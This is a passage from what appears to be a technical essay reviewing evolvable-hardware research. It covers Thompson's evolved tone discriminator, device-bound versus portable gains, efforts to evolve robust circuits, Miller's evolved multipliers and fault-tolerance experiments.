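Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous reach a similarly divided conclusion in *Evolving oscillators in silico*. The frequencies of their evolved circuits depended on the temperature and on the particular piece of silicon, which they regard as bad for conventional products but possibly good for adaptive computing, in which hardware adjusts itself to its circumstances. They also found that running the FPGA's transistors below the specified voltage often produced more and better solutions. This helps the search,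 but a circuit that needs the lower voltage operates from the start outside the range in which the manufacturer guarantees the chip's behaviour.

Whitley and colleagues go further and argue that it is wasteful to ignore a chip's imperfections when evolution might be able to use them. They cite Takahashi and colleagues (2006), who used a genetic algorithm to adjust the clock timing of chips after manufacture, so that parts whose clock signals had drifted apart could work in step. This supports the case for tuning each device individually, as is done today with some analog computing hardware. It gives less support to unconstrained evolution, because the chips were clocked and the adjustment helped them keep to the digital rules.

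### Retuning each chip

If every chip has usable effects and only their strengths differ, a manufacturer could evolve a circuit once and then adapt it to each chip. Thompson's move to a new region gives a rough idea of the cost:

100 generations × 50 circuits × 5 seconds = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours.

This is a fiftieth of the original run, but still a lot for a small circuit. A batch of 1,000 chips would take one test rig around 290 days.

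A faster option is to try the fifty existing circuits on each new chip and keep the best one, without any further evolution. That takes 250 seconds per chip, or about three days for the batch. Thompson's result suggests this could work, because one of the fifty was almost perfect in the new region straight away. But he tried only one new region, and nobody knows how often one of the fifty would work that well on a different chip.

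*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches, which largely removes the loading delay that slowed Whitley and colleagues. Faster electronics wouldn't help much with Thompson's task, however, because the delay there came from playing the tones. Retuning would be much quicker for a circuit that handles, say, radio signals, because a test could take a fraction of a millisecond.

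Retuning in the field is harder than retuning in the factory, because the circuit may be needed before the search finishes. Greenwood, in *On the Practicality of Using Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method*, argues that nobody should call such a method effective without showing that it restores the circuit before a deadline. In one example, the controller that points a satellite's antenna has aged and needs a new compensating circuit. Loading a candidate takes 3.8 milliseconds and testing it takes 625. With 100 candidates in each of 500 generations, the search takes about 8.7 hours. If the satellite has a communication session every 10 hours and can miss one but not two in a row, the search is fast enough, because it finishes before the session after the missed one. With sessions every 6 hours, it would finish too late.

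By this standard the tone discriminator would do badly outdoors. The temperature often changes by more than 10 degrees in a day, so a 7-hour search that begins when errors appear could easily end after the temperature has changed again. Each product would also need a tone generator, a way to measure the output and a processor to run the search, while the evolved circuit would save only a handful of cells.

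Another possibility is to do all the searching in advance. Tech Briefs describes a proposal to evolve several circuits for the same job, each for a small part of the temperature range, so that together they cover all of it. In one trial, an AND gate evolved at 27 °C gave a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C, and the experimenters then evolved a new gate for 180 °C. Searching in advance removes the wait, but the system needs a thermometer and enough memory for all the versions. For Thompson's circuit, one version for every 10 degrees between 0 and 70 °C would take seven strings of 1,800 bits, or 12,600 bits in all, compared with 216 configuration bits for the twelve cells that the circuit might save.

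That is a poor trade-off for a tone discriminator used indoors, but it could be a very good one for electronics on a planetary probe, where an ordinary design may stop working altogether. Experimenters have used evolution to restore rectifiers, amplifiers and filters on a programmable chip at temperatures up to 280 °C. In such cases, there may be no slightly larger, robust circuit to use instead.

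### What analysis can rule out

Unconstrained circuits might also fail when nothing around them has changed. Even a simple dynamical system can run normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to a different kind of behaviour. Thompson tested each circuit for five seconds at a time, so selection could not remove a circuit that fails once a week.

Analysis can sometimes address this worry even when nobody fully understands the circuit. In the tone discriminator, every high input resets all the feedback loops except the one that holds the output, and this happens at least 1,000 times a second. Each reset erases the loops' earlier state, so odd behaviour is very unlikely to build up over hours.

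The reset doesn't protect the circuit against heat, ageing or a change of chip, and it can't correct a slow drift in the unidentified physical quantity that records the length of a pulse. An engineer who wanted to use the circuit could be fairly confident that it won't fail spontaneously, but would still need to test it on many chips and at many temperatures.

### Gains that survive a move, gains tied to one chip, and false gains

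A high score on one chip can have different causes, but the objection treats every unreliable saving alike. A *portable gain* is a real improvement that any chip of the same type can provide. A *device-bound gain* is a real improvement that depends on one chip or a narrow range of conditions. A *measurement artefact* is an apparent improvement that comes from the test equipment or its surroundings, in a circuit that doesn't do the intended job.

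The small robot controller that Thompson and colleagues evolved probably had a portable gain, since it doesn't seem to have relied on the details of one memory chip. The objection fails against portable gains because its third premise is false for them.

The tone discriminator had a device-bound gain. It told the tones apart, but reliably only on one piece of silicon and in a narrow range of temperatures. Here the objection correctly counts the retuning, temperature control or spare configurations needed to make the circuit reliable, which enthusiasts can easily leave out. For a dozen cells, these measures probably outweigh the saving.

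When a circuit passes its test only through a measurement artefact, there is no saving even on the test bench, so calling the saving unreliable is too generous. For example, the oscillators of Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous passed their test by aliasing a harmonic (a whole-number multiple) of the target frequency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 100 kHz and the instrument reads the output a million times a second. An oscillator at 900 kHz completes nine-tenths of a cycle between readings. Its readings look exactly like those from a circuit that completes one-tenth of a cycle, so the instrument reports 100 kHz. Someone who needed 100 kHz would get a signal nine times too fast. Changing the reading rate exposes the error. At 1.1 million readings a second, the same circuit appears to run at 200 kHz, while a true 100 kHz oscillator still appears to run at 100 kHz.

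The surroundings of a test can mislead in the same way. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a run meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating signal. One circuit instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. According to a news report quoted in Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), it took exhaustive testing to find the antenna, a long track on the circuit board. Bird thought a single mutation had probably made the reception possible.

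The task was to generate an oscillation, but the radio only passed on a signal from a nearby computer. The test condition c₀ included that working computer, although the experimenters hadn't thought of it as part of the circuit. Without it, the circuit has no signal to amplify, on any chip and at any temperature. The radio is therefore not a device-bound gain, even though its output did oscillate as long as it stayed in that room.

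Bird and Layzell saw the result as more than a failure. In a passage reproduced in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, they call the radio only the second physical device, as far as they know, to have built its own sensor by a process like biological evolution, after an electrochemical "ear" by the cybernetician Gordon Pask. They argue that such sensors can appear only when real parts respond to many influences and the experimenter hasn't fixed what each part is for. The effect that spoiled the oscillator is a gain for someone who wants new kinds of sensor, so whether an effect counts as an artefact depends on the task as well as the circuit.

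A few simple tests can help to tell the cases apart:

| | Another chip, no changes | Another chip, after retuning | Same chip and temperature, different instruments and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable gain | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Device-bound gain | Shrinks or disappears | Often returns | Remains |
| Measurement artefact | May remain | May return | Disappears |

Retuning alone can't expose an artefact, because evolution with the same faulty test may exploit the same fault again. A second chip can't expose one either if it sits beside the same computer. Thompson's circuit passes the test in the last column, because the oscilloscope showed it switching cleanly between the tones without help from the integrator that had scored it.

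## Evolving for robustness without fixing how the circuit works

Thompson's tone discriminator evolved in one corner of one chip, and the scoring didn't penalise failure anywhere else. Its fragility is therefore weak evidence about whether evolution could have produced an equally strange circuit that worked on every chip. A direct test would leave the circuit's structure as free as before and change only the scoring, so that a candidate has to work in many conditions to score well.

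Thompson took this approach in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), and Thompson and Layzell used it again in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), with a clock available to the circuit. Gordon and Bentley review both experiments without giving cell counts, temperature ranges or numbers of generations. The approach extends Thompson's earlier proposal, in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, to make fault tolerance part of the task's specification instead of relying on redundant parts.

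### Choosing the conditions

To define the operational envelope, Thompson listed the factors that affected the original discriminator when they varied. Gordon and Bentley name seven of them. The explanations in the second column draw on ordinary electronics.

| Parameter | Why it can change what a circuit does |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Heat slows the gates and greatly increases leakage currents |
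| Power supply | Gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage |
| Fabrication | Transistors differ between batches and between chips |
| Packaging | The case affects cooling and adds stray capacitance at the pins |
| Electronic surroundings | Neighbouring circuits cause interference |
| Output load | An output changes more slowly when it has to drive more capacitance |
| Position on the FPGA | Nominally identical cells differ slightly, as do the routes to the pins |

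Thompson (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, describes the strategy as evolving robustness "tailored to the task, the circuit, and the medium". The conventional digital rules protect every signal in every circuit to much the same standard, whereas testing across the envelope selects only for the protection needed to score well. If an internal signal can vary by a volt without disturbing the output, there is no selection pressure to steady it. This is the main argument that evolved robustness might sacrifice less than robustness a designer imposes through rules.

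### Scoring one circuit on several chips

The computer loads the same candidate into several chips, each in a different condition, and scores it on each. It then combines the scores into one number. Gordon and Bentley don't report the formula, but an invented example with five chips shows why the choice matters.

| | Scores on the five chips | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 80 | 0 |
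| Circuit B | 75, 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 |

Selecting on the average score favors A, which fails completely on one chip. Selecting on the minimum score favors B, which has the better worst case. But the minimum gives the search less guidance, because a circuit that improves on four chips doesn't score higher until it also improves on the fifth. A compromise is to penalize uneven scores by subtracting half the gap between the best and worst chips from the average. A then scores 30 and B scores 75, and an improvement on any chip other than the best one raises the score.

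Testing each candidate on five chips needn't take five times as long, since one tone generator can drive all five at once. Whitley and colleagues couldn't divide their candidates among boards because the boards differed. Here every candidate runs on every board, so such differences are part of the test.

### Five chips and no clock

For the 1998 run, Thompson took the final population of the original experiment and evolved it further on five FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of the envelope. According to Gordon and Bentley, "a level of robustness evolved in four out of five cases".

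The "cases" in that sentence could be the five chips, separate runs or separate tests. If they were the chips, the circuit still failed on one of them and wasn't fully robust. If they were five independent runs, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. "A level of robustness" may also mean only that the circuits became less fragile.

Even on the least favourable reading, the result suggests that an unclocked circuit from this population did not have to remain dependent on one chip. The population had adapted to a single chip for thousands of generations, and further evolution under a different test made it less dependent on that chip.

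It isn't clear whether the circuits kept their original way of measuring time, but a rough estimate suggests that they could have done so only over a modest temperature range. The original circuit's unsteady band, from 1.6 to 4.5 kHz, had to stay between its two test tones, at 1.04 and 10.4 kHz. If a leakage current sets the edges of the band, which nobody has confirmed, both edges would double with every 10 degrees of warming. The upper edge would reach the fast tone if the circuit warmed by 12 degrees, and the lower edge would reach the slow tone if it cooled by 6, so the circuit would work over a range of about 18 degrees.

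Evolution could widen that range by narrowing the band, but only up to a point. Even with a perfectly sharp boundary, the tones are only a factor of ten apart, and a boundary that doubles every 10 degrees moves by a factor of ten in

10 × log₂(10) ≈ 33 degrees.

From 0 to 70 °C it would change by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. If the guess about leakage is right, fine adjustment could not make the original mechanism work across the commercial range. The circuit would need either a second effect that drifts in the opposite direction and cancels the first, or a different way of measuring time.

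### A clock that evolution could ignore

In 2000, Thompson and Layzell ran a similar experiment, again scoring the circuits across the envelope, but added a 6 MHz clock signal as an extra input. Evolution could connect the clock to any part of the circuit or leave it unconnected.

The evolved circuit did use the clock. A clock would help because the circuit could count ticks to measure how long the input stays high. If the tones were again 1 and 10 kHz, that would be 3,000 ticks during the slow tone and 300 during the fast one. A ten-bit counter whose last bit turns on at tick 512 can tell them apart, and it fails only if the clock runs more than 1.7 times too fast or nearly six times too slow. Quartz clocks are far more accurate than that, so temperature would hardly affect a circuit that counts ticks. Gordon and Bentley don't explain how the evolved circuit used its clock, and it may not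 have counted in this way.

Thompson and Layzell also simulated the robust circuit in PSpice, using a digital simulation in which each gate has only a logical function and a delay. The simulated circuit behaved exactly like the real one, whereas the original discriminator never told the tones apart in simulation. The robust circuit therefore did not depend on whatever properties of the silicon, beyond logic and delays, the original had relied on.

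However, a match in simulation doesn't prove that a circuit is robust. Each simulation assumes one set of delays, and a circuit that depends on which of two signals arrives first can work with those delays and fail with slightly different ones. The tests on real chips add evidence of robustness, because delays differ from chip to chip and change with temperature. Kuyucu (2010) notes in *Evolution of circuits in hardware and the evolvability of artificial development* that evolving digital circuits on real hardware can cause reliability problems, and develops mechanisms to avoid them.

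The simulated waveforms also contained many transients, brief pulses that a purely logical description leaves out. An AND gate can easily produce one by accident if it receives a signal directly at one input and through an inverter at the other. Logically, its output is always 0. But if the inverter takes 5 nanoseconds, both inputs are 1 for 5 nanoseconds after the signal rises, and the gate puts out a short pulse. This is harmless in a conventional clocked circuit, because the memory elements read their inputs only after such pulses have died away. In an evolved circuit, a memory element might read the pulse, which would make the circuit depend on the inverter's delay. Gordon and Bentley don't report whether any of the transients affected the result, though even harmless ones use some energy.

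These transients led Thompson to hypothesize that evolution can find circuits that are robust and portable because they stay within the digital abstraction, but that lie outside the part of it human designers explore. Designers usually add their own rules, such as dividing the circuit into modules and keeping its timing tidy, but a circuit can break many of these rules and still behave digitally. If he is right, requiring evolved circuits to follow conventional design rules excludes some that are already robust.

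Researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory did something loosely similar. They evolved a finite state machine by rewarding state-machine behaviour without requiring every candidate to be a state machine. Gordon and Bentley report that working state machines appeared only towards the end of the runs, and that it wasn't clear whether the earlier exploration had helped. So selection can lead a search to an orderly class of circuits without a rule that confines it there, but the extra freedom may not help.

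### What robustness took away

The simulation result seems to support the view that robustness loses the benefit of exploiting physics, because the fragile circuit used an effect outside the digital model and the robust circuit didn't. Someone who values evolved hardware for finding new uses of silicon would count this as a loss.

Thompson's hypothesis suggests that some of the gain may have survived, because the circuit was still unconventional and no human had chosen its structure. The two views are compatible, since one is about which physical effects the circuit uses and the other is about how its gates are arranged, but they lead to different predictions about size. If the original circuit was small because it used an accidental property of the chip as a timer, a robust circuit should need extra cells or an external clock to replace it. But Thompson attributed the small size to populations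 drifting towards circuits with fewer cells that a mutation can harm. That would apply to robust circuits too, so much of the compactness might remain.

Cell counts for the robust circuits would help to decide between these explanations, but Gordon and Bentley don't give any. The loss from robustness also depends on what f measures. If f is the original score, the loss could be close to zero, because the original circuit scored almost perfectly in the conditions where it evolved, and so does any circuit that separates the tones cleanly. If f measures compactness, the loss is the number of extra cells, and perhaps the addition of the clock.

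In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson separated the claim that evolution can explore unconventional circuits from the claim that some of them are better than conventional ones. He considered the first true and the second only "a good working" hypothesis. The 2000 circuit supports the first claim, but testing the second requires a comparison with a good human design that has the same clock. A human design using the ten-bit counter might need 23 to 33 cells, counted the same way as for the competing ring-oscillator design. An evolved circuit would probably have to use fewer than about 20 to be clearly smaller.

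### Separating the clock from the demand for robustness

In the 2000 experiment, Thompson and Layzell made two changes to the original. They tested the circuits across an envelope of operating conditions, and they gave them a clock. Either change, or the combination, could have caused the shift towards digital behaviour. Of the four possible combinations of envelope and clock, with or without each, one has not been tested.

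| | No clock available | Clock available |
|---|---|---|
| Scored in one condition | Original discriminator | Missing |
| Scored across the envelope | 1998 experiment | 2000 experiment |

The missing experiment is to evolve circuits on one chip, in one condition, with the clock available. If those circuits also used the clock and worked in a digital simulation, the clock would be enough to explain the change. Evolution may use the easiest source of timing, and a clock is much easier to exploit than an obscure property of the silicon. The small robot controller of 1995 gives this some support. It evolved without being tested across an envelope, and when evolution could choose which signals to clock, the controller used a mixture of clocked and unclocked ones. But that was a different task on different hardware.

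The 1998 experiment fills the bottom-left cell only partly, because it started from an already evolved population. Gordon and Bentley also don't mention a digital simulation of its circuits. If a simulation failed to reproduce the circuits' behaviour, the circuits would be the best evidence that a circuit can exploit physics and still work on several chips.

A proper comparison would run all four versions from random populations, for the same number of generations, with several runs of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average sizes of the resulting circuits are:

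| | No clock available | Clock available |
|---|---|---|
| Scored in one condition | 30 cells | 18 cells |
| Scored across the envelope | 44 cells | 22 cells |

In this example, a robust circuit needs 14 more cells without a clock and 4 more with one. Someone who compared only the original kind of experiment with the 2000 kind would see the size fall from 30 cells to 22, and might conclude that robustness makes the circuit 8 cells smaller.

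The experimenters would also need to reward small size once a circuit meets its specification. Otherwise they would be comparing sizes that selection had never acted on. Stopping the clock would show which circuits depend on it, and simulations with a range of delays would show which behave digitally. With ten runs of each version and about two weeks per run, the experiment would take 80 weeks on one set of equipment like Thompson's. Shortening each burst of tone from 500 to 50 milliseconds would still leave 50 cycles of the slow tone and would reduce the total to about two months, plus the time to load the circuits.

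Adrian Stoica's group had the opposite problem to Koza's: its circuits worked on real hardware but not always in simulation. Gordon and Bentley describe how the group responded by evaluating some circuits in each generation in a simulator and others in hardware, which favours circuits that work in both. The group also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two, which could test the role of physics more directly.

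Combined with an operational envelope, the reverse version would reward circuits that work on every chip but fail in a digital simulation. A success would show that evolved circuits can exploit physics and be robust at the same time. The experimenters would have to inspect the winning circuit carefully, because it might be an ordinary counter plus a few cells whose only effect is to make it fail in simulation. If no such circuit evolved, the result would be harder to interpret, since the search might have missed circuits that exist.

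### What a handful of conditions can miss

No experimenter can test a circuit with every input under every operating condition. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 inputs, which has 2⁸⁰ possible input patterns. Testing each pattern once, at a million patterns a second, would take about 38 billion years. An operational envelope has fewer dimensions, but even two settings for each of the seven parameters give 2⁷, or 128, combinations. Testing all of them at five seconds each would take more than ten minutes per candidate, and a run of 250,000 evaluations would take about five years on a single test rig.

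Five chips cover at most five of those combinations at a time. They can include both settings of every parameter, but not every pair of settings, such as high temperature together with low voltage. Covering every pair takes at least six tests when there are seven parameters with two settings each. The way the settings are paired also matters. Cold generally speeds up the kind of gates in these chips, so a slow chip kept cold may behave much like an average chip at room temperature. If the experimenter cools the slow chip and heats the fast one, the two tests may be fairly mild. The harder tests would heat the slow chip and cool the fast one.

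Another weakness of testing only at the limits of the envelope is the assumption that a circuit which works at both ends of a range also works in the middle. That is usually reasonable for gate delays in a conventional design, because they tend to change steadily with temperature, but it may not hold for an evolved circuit. Suppose a circuit makes a slow rhythm from the difference in frequency between two fast oscillators. At 0 °C the first oscillator runs 1 kHz faster than the second, and it slows steadily relative to the second until, at 70 °C, it runs 1 kHz slower. The rhythm is 1 kHz at both ends of the range but disappears at 35 °C, where the oscillators have the same frequency.

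Success on five chips is also weak evidence that a circuit will work on a thousand more. A circuit that fails on 45% of all chips still has a 5% chance of running correctly on five chosen at random. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the circuit has to run on about 300 chips without a failure. These chips must have played no part in its evolution, because selection has already favoured circuits that suit the chips used there. This final check takes much less time than evolution. Three hundred tests of five seconds take 25 minutes, not counting the time to swap the chips.

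Changing the conditions from one generation to the next could cover more of the envelope without much extra testing, but results from another part of the field suggest that it may not make circuits robust. Gordon and Bentley describe attempts by Miller and Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, scoring it on only some of its 64 possible inputs. The evolved circuits could not multiply in general, even when the experimenters drew a new random set of inputs for every generation. Selection apparently did not preserve what earlier generations had got right once the relevant inputs dropped out of the test.

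Success may carry over to untested operating conditions more readily than to untested multiplier inputs. A chip at 40 °C is physically similar to the same chip at 41 °C, whereas a circuit that gets 3 × 5 right can easily get 3 × 6 wrong. Miller and Thomson's work on square roots fits this explanation, since some of their circuits were acceptable despite incomplete testing when the missing cases mainly affected the least significant digits. But the two oscillators show that a circuit's behaviour can also change sharply within a range of temperatures, so similar conditions don't guarantee similar behaviour.

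Better ways of choosing tests might reduce the time and computation needed to evolve robust circuits. *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits* (2010) reports using surrogate models and co-evolution to speed up the search for robust analog circuits, then testing physical versions. A surrogate model quickly predicts a score that would be slow to measure. In co-evolution, the tests can evolve alongside the circuits and be rewarded for exposing failures, which could direct the search towards the operating conditions where circuits perform worst. Co-evolving the tests doesn't always help, though. Lohn and colleagues compared four methods on an amplifier design problem and found that co-evolved tests and an unchanging test both performed best. For circuits that exploit device physics, a surrogate's predictions may also leave out the effect that makes the circuit work.

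## Compact circuits within digital logic, and what fault tolerance adds to them

The clocked tone discriminator of 2000 suggested that an evolved circuit can look strange to an engineer and still behave digitally. If such circuits can also be small, then some of their compactness doesn't depend on device physics, and making them robust need not remove it. The most direct evidence comes from adders and multipliers that Julian Miller and several collaborators evolved in simulation. The simulated gates were ideal, with no leakage or stray capacitance, and the circuits had no feedback loops, so any reduction in size had to come from the logic rather than device physics.

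### Adders and multipliers made of ideal gates

In *The Genetic Algorithm as a Discovery Engine*, Miller, Kalganova and colleagues describe a genotype that lists the function of each cell in a grid and the sources of its inputs. A cell can take inputs only from columns to its left. The available functions included AND, OR, exclusive-OR (XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ), versions of these with inverted inputs, and multiplexers.

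A one-bit adder adds two bits and a carry from the previous column. The conventional version uses five gates. Evolution found a version with three, two XORs and a multiplexer, although engineers had recently discovered the same circuit. A multiplexer can be built from two ANDs and an OR, and counted that way the evolved adder also has five gates. It is smaller only on a chip like the XC6216, where a multiplexer takes up one cell, just as an AND gate does.

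Multipliers are harder. The conventional design follows long multiplication, with AND gates to multiply single bits and adders to sum the results. For two-bit numbers this takes seven gates, after the designer removes an unneeded one. Miller and colleagues ran evolution 1,000 times for 50,000 generations each. They got 992 correct circuits, of which 139 had seven gates and none had fewer.

Evolution first saved gates on three-bit multipliers, for which the best conventional design has 30 two-input gates. This time Miller and colleagues allowed only AND, AND with one input inverted, and XOR. Of 550 runs, each lasting around three million generations, 178 produced a correct multiplier, and 29 of those had fewer than 30 gates. The smallest had 27, but one was redundant, leaving 26. Miller, Job and Vassilev later reported, in *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits*, three-bit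 multipliers 20% smaller than the best known conventional design, which works out to 24 gates.

About two-thirds of the 550 runs never produced a working multiplier. Vassilev, Job and Miller (2000), in *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits*, avoided this by starting from the conventional design, which already works. Many genotypes describe equally good circuits, and a chain of small mutations can connect them without breaking the multiplier at any step. The search can therefore move far from the conventional layout while keeping only correct circuits.

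| Multiplier | Best conventional design (two-input gates) | Smallest evolved design | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit | 7 | 7 | none |
| Three-bit | 30 | 23 | 23.3% |
| Four-bit | 64 | 57 | 10.9% |

(The 64 is calculated from the percentage Vassilev and colleagues give.) The saving is seven gates in both of the larger circuits, so it is a smaller percentage of the largest one. Larger multipliers may offer less to save, or the search may get harder. Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, reports no significant relation between the complexity of evolved circuits and their novelty. This gives some support to the second explanation, but two multipliers are too few to decide.

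The saving also depends on how gates are counted. If the conventional three-bit design can use multiplexers, it falls from 30 gates to 26, and the evolved circuit saves three gates instead of seven. The evolved circuit's count of 23 gates (14 ANDs and 9 XORs) excludes two inverters. Gate count is also only a rough guide to area. In ordinary chip technology, an AND gate takes six transistors and a NOR gate (an OR with its output inverted) takes four, so computing NOT(AB + CD) from two ANDs and a NOR takes 16. A single compound gate can do it with eight. This standard technique gives a larger percentage saving than any in the table.

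Even so, a saving of 10 to 23% is in the same range as that of the original tone discriminator, which was estimated to save at most about a quarter compared with a hand-designed circuit. The tasks are too different for a close comparison. But the multipliers' saving is portable, because they would work on any chip whose gates perform their logic functions correctly.

### Why conventional methods missed the smaller circuits

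Miller and colleagues argue that engineers miss some circuits because of the algebra they use. Engineers usually simplify logic in Boolean algebra, which uses AND, OR and NOT, or in Reed-Muller algebra, which uses AND, XOR and NOT. Working within either one, they only reach circuits that it can express directly, and miss those that mix all of these operations or use multiplexers. Evolution doesn't manipulate expressions, so it can mix gates freely.

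The example given is a function that needs only a multiplexer and one other gate, but six gates (three ANDs and three ORs) in Boolean form. This comparison overstates the difference. One of the three AND terms is redundant, so four gates are enough, and a multiplexer counts as three gates.

The explanation also doesn't fit their best result, a 26-gate multiplier built only from XORs and ANDs, some of the ANDs with an inverted input. These gates all belong to Reed-Muller algebra, so an engineer could have written the circuit down in that algebra, but would have had little reason to look for it.

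Their comparison of the two layouts offers a more convincing explanation. In the conventional three-bit multiplier, the lowest bit of the answer is used only as an output. In the evolved circuit, it also helps to produce the third and fourth bits. The conventional design is built from standard adders, and an engineer who treats each adder as a finished part won't notice that two of them could share a gate. So the saving seems to come from relaxing a structural constraint, modularity, while keeping the digital abstraction. Thompson suspected something similar about the clocked discriminator.

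Conventional multipliers are modular, however, so an engineer can extend one to any number of bits by adding more of the same modules. Miller and colleagues hoped to find a similar rule by evolving a series of circuits of increasing size. This worked for adders, since the best two-bit adder was two of the three-cell adders in a chain, an arrangement engineers had used for decades. They found no repeating module in the multipliers, so nobody can extend the evolved designs to 32 bits in the same way. A possible clue is that one pattern, two ANDs feeding an AND with an inverted input, occurred 94 times in the evolved two-bit multipliers and never in the conventional one.

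### Checking a circuit for every input

An engineer can prove that a small circuit of ideal gates is correct by trying every input, which means 64 patterns for a three-bit multiplier and 256 for a four-bit one. No equivalent test can prove the correctness of a circuit that depends on device physics.

A 32-bit multiplier has 2⁶⁴ input patterns, far too many to try, so engineers use formal proof to check that a new circuit matches the old one. A program searches for an input on which the two circuits give different answers. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent.

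The same kind of optimisation is now used on commercial designs. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests select among them. DeepMind tried it on a circuit that multiplies matrices in Google's AI chips. Engineers had already optimised this arithmetic circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve changed its description to remove some unnecessary bits. DeepMind required the new version to pass verification, the chip's designers confirmed it was correct, and Google adopted it for a forthcoming chip.

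DeepMind also acknowledged that the software that later turns such descriptions into gates had found the same saving independently, so the change may not make the finished chip any smaller. Automatic tools have improved a great deal since 2000, and a multiplier that beat the best conventional design then might not beat a good tool's output today.

### Multipliers made of noisy gates

Ideal gates never fail, so these multipliers don't show what robustness costs. Miller and Hartmann, in *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, added imperfections to the simulation. Their "messy" gate is a multiplexer whose signals can take any value, not just 0 and 1:

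y = a(1 − c) + bc + mr

Here a and b are the data inputs, c is the control input, m is the messiness and r is a random number between −1 and 1. With m = 0 and inputs of 0 or 1, the gate is an ordinary multiplexer, which outputs a when c is 0 and b when c is 1. A second type of gate inverts b. Only the circuit's final outputs are rounded to 0 or 1.

Unlike a real logic gate, a messy gate doesn't remove noise from its inputs. As long as the signals stay between 0 and 1, a small error in one input can reach the output at up to its full size, and the gate then adds noise of its own. With m = 0.25, a value of 1 that passes through two gates in a row can fall to 0.5, where rounding may give the wrong answer. Miller and Hartmann say in *Untidy Evolution* that they didn't intend the model as realistic electronics.

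The task was again the two-bit multiplier, which has four outputs and 16 input patterns, for a total of 64 output bits. Miller and Hartmann evolved about 500 circuits at each of six noise levels from m = 0 to m = 0.25. They tested each candidate with 15 sets of random numbers and continued evolution until a candidate got all 64 bits right with every set. Robustness therefore mainly increased the time evolution took, from an average of 2,000 generations without noise to more than 30,000 at m = 0.25.

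The noise-tolerant circuits tended to be smaller than those evolved without noise. Miller and Hartmann suggest that every extra gate adds noise, so selection removes unneeded gates. But this doesn't mean that robustness makes the best possible circuit smaller. Nothing rewarded small size in the runs without noise, so many of those circuits carried unnecessary gates. The smallest multiplier anyone had found using ideal versions of these gates had seven gates.

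The finished circuits had passed 15 tests, but when Miller and Hartmann tested them 50 more times with new random numbers, the average score fell slightly below 64. Even a drop of a fraction of a bit matters, because a multiplier that sometimes gives a wrong answer is useless for most purposes.

### What evolution gains when the noise stays fixed

In another experiment, Miller and Hartmann chose each gate's random number once and kept it for the whole run. This made the noise a fixed offset that differed from gate to gate, much as the cells of a real chip differ slightly from one another. They also rewarded correct circuits for leaving gates unused, so selection favoured small circuits.

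Most circuits with small offsets had seven gates. When m was above 0.2, a few had six, but never more than about 6%. One six-gate circuit, evolved at m = 0.4, had offsets from −0.39 to 0.40. An offset of 0.4 turns a gate's 0 into 0.4, an intermediate value that doesn't exist in digital logic and that later gates can use.

This is the closest the literature comes to a controlled test of whether exploiting physics saves hardware, because the "physics" here is a single known number for each gate. The saving was one gate in seven, or 14%. We can also tell that this saving was device-bound without testing the circuit on other offsets. If the circuit worked with every set of offsets up to 0.4, it would also work with all of them at zero, making it a six-gate digital multiplier. No such circuit exists if seven gates is the minimum, as it appears to be.

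In this small setting, robustness takes at least one gate in seven. It could take more, since nobody has shown that a seven-gate circuit can tolerate offsets of 0.4. The difference in search time was even larger than the difference in size, because it was much easier for evolution to use a particular set of imperfections than to tolerate all of them. Evolution with fixed offsets took only slightly longer at higher values of m, whereas random noise of just 0.25 made it take 15 times as long.

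### Gates that fail completely

Miller and Hartmann also tested whether circuits evolved with noise could survive a broken gate. They forced the outputs of randomly chosen gates to 1 rather than 0, because 50 of the multiplier's 64 correct output bits are 0 and forcing outputs to 0 would leave most of them right. Among small circuits, those evolved with noise were not clearly better than the others.

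Miller and Hartmann then rewarded large circuits, up to the limit of 30 gates. Large circuits evolved at m = 0.25 lost accuracy more gradually as faults accumulated than large circuits evolved without noise, even though they had not been selected for surviving faults. Circuits selected for their performance with faults did better still, but evolving them took more computing. However, Miller and Hartmann had to accept some large circuits that made errors even with no broken gates, and they did not compare their circuits with a conventional fault-tolerant design.

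A rough count suggests that such a comparison would have been demanding. An engineer could make three copies of the seven-gate multiplier, for 21 gates, and take a majority vote on each output. With these gate types, a voter needs two gates. One checks whether the first two copies differ, and the other selects the third copy if they do and the first copy if they don't. Four outputs need eight voter gates, for a total of 29. Without noise, this circuit gives perfect answers after any single fault, unless the fault is in one of the four gates that produce the final outputs.

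How much the triplicated version improves on the original seven gates depends on the measure. If exactly one gate fails, the fault can cause errors in every case in the original but in only 4 cases out of 29, or 14%, in the triplicated version, about one-seventh the rate. This measure leaves out that a circuit with more gates is more likely to have one fail. If each gate fails with the same small probability p, the chance of a harmful fault is about 7p in the original and 4p in the triplicated version, so the 22 extra gates reduce that chance by only 43%.

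Published results are hard to compare because they depend on the measure used. In *Evolved fault tolerance in evolvable hardware*, Canham and Tyrrell (2002) included faults in the fitness test of an oscillator on a Xilinx FPGA and reported a 12-fold increase in fault tolerance over a control. To weigh that gain against any extra circuitry, an engineer would also need the sizes of the two circuits and the probability of each fault. In *Addressing the Metric Challenge*, a paper on evolved and traditional fault-tolerant circuits, Haddow, Djupdal and Hartmann (2007) concede that much of the field, including their own work, may deal with "toy problems".

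### Circuits that report their own faults

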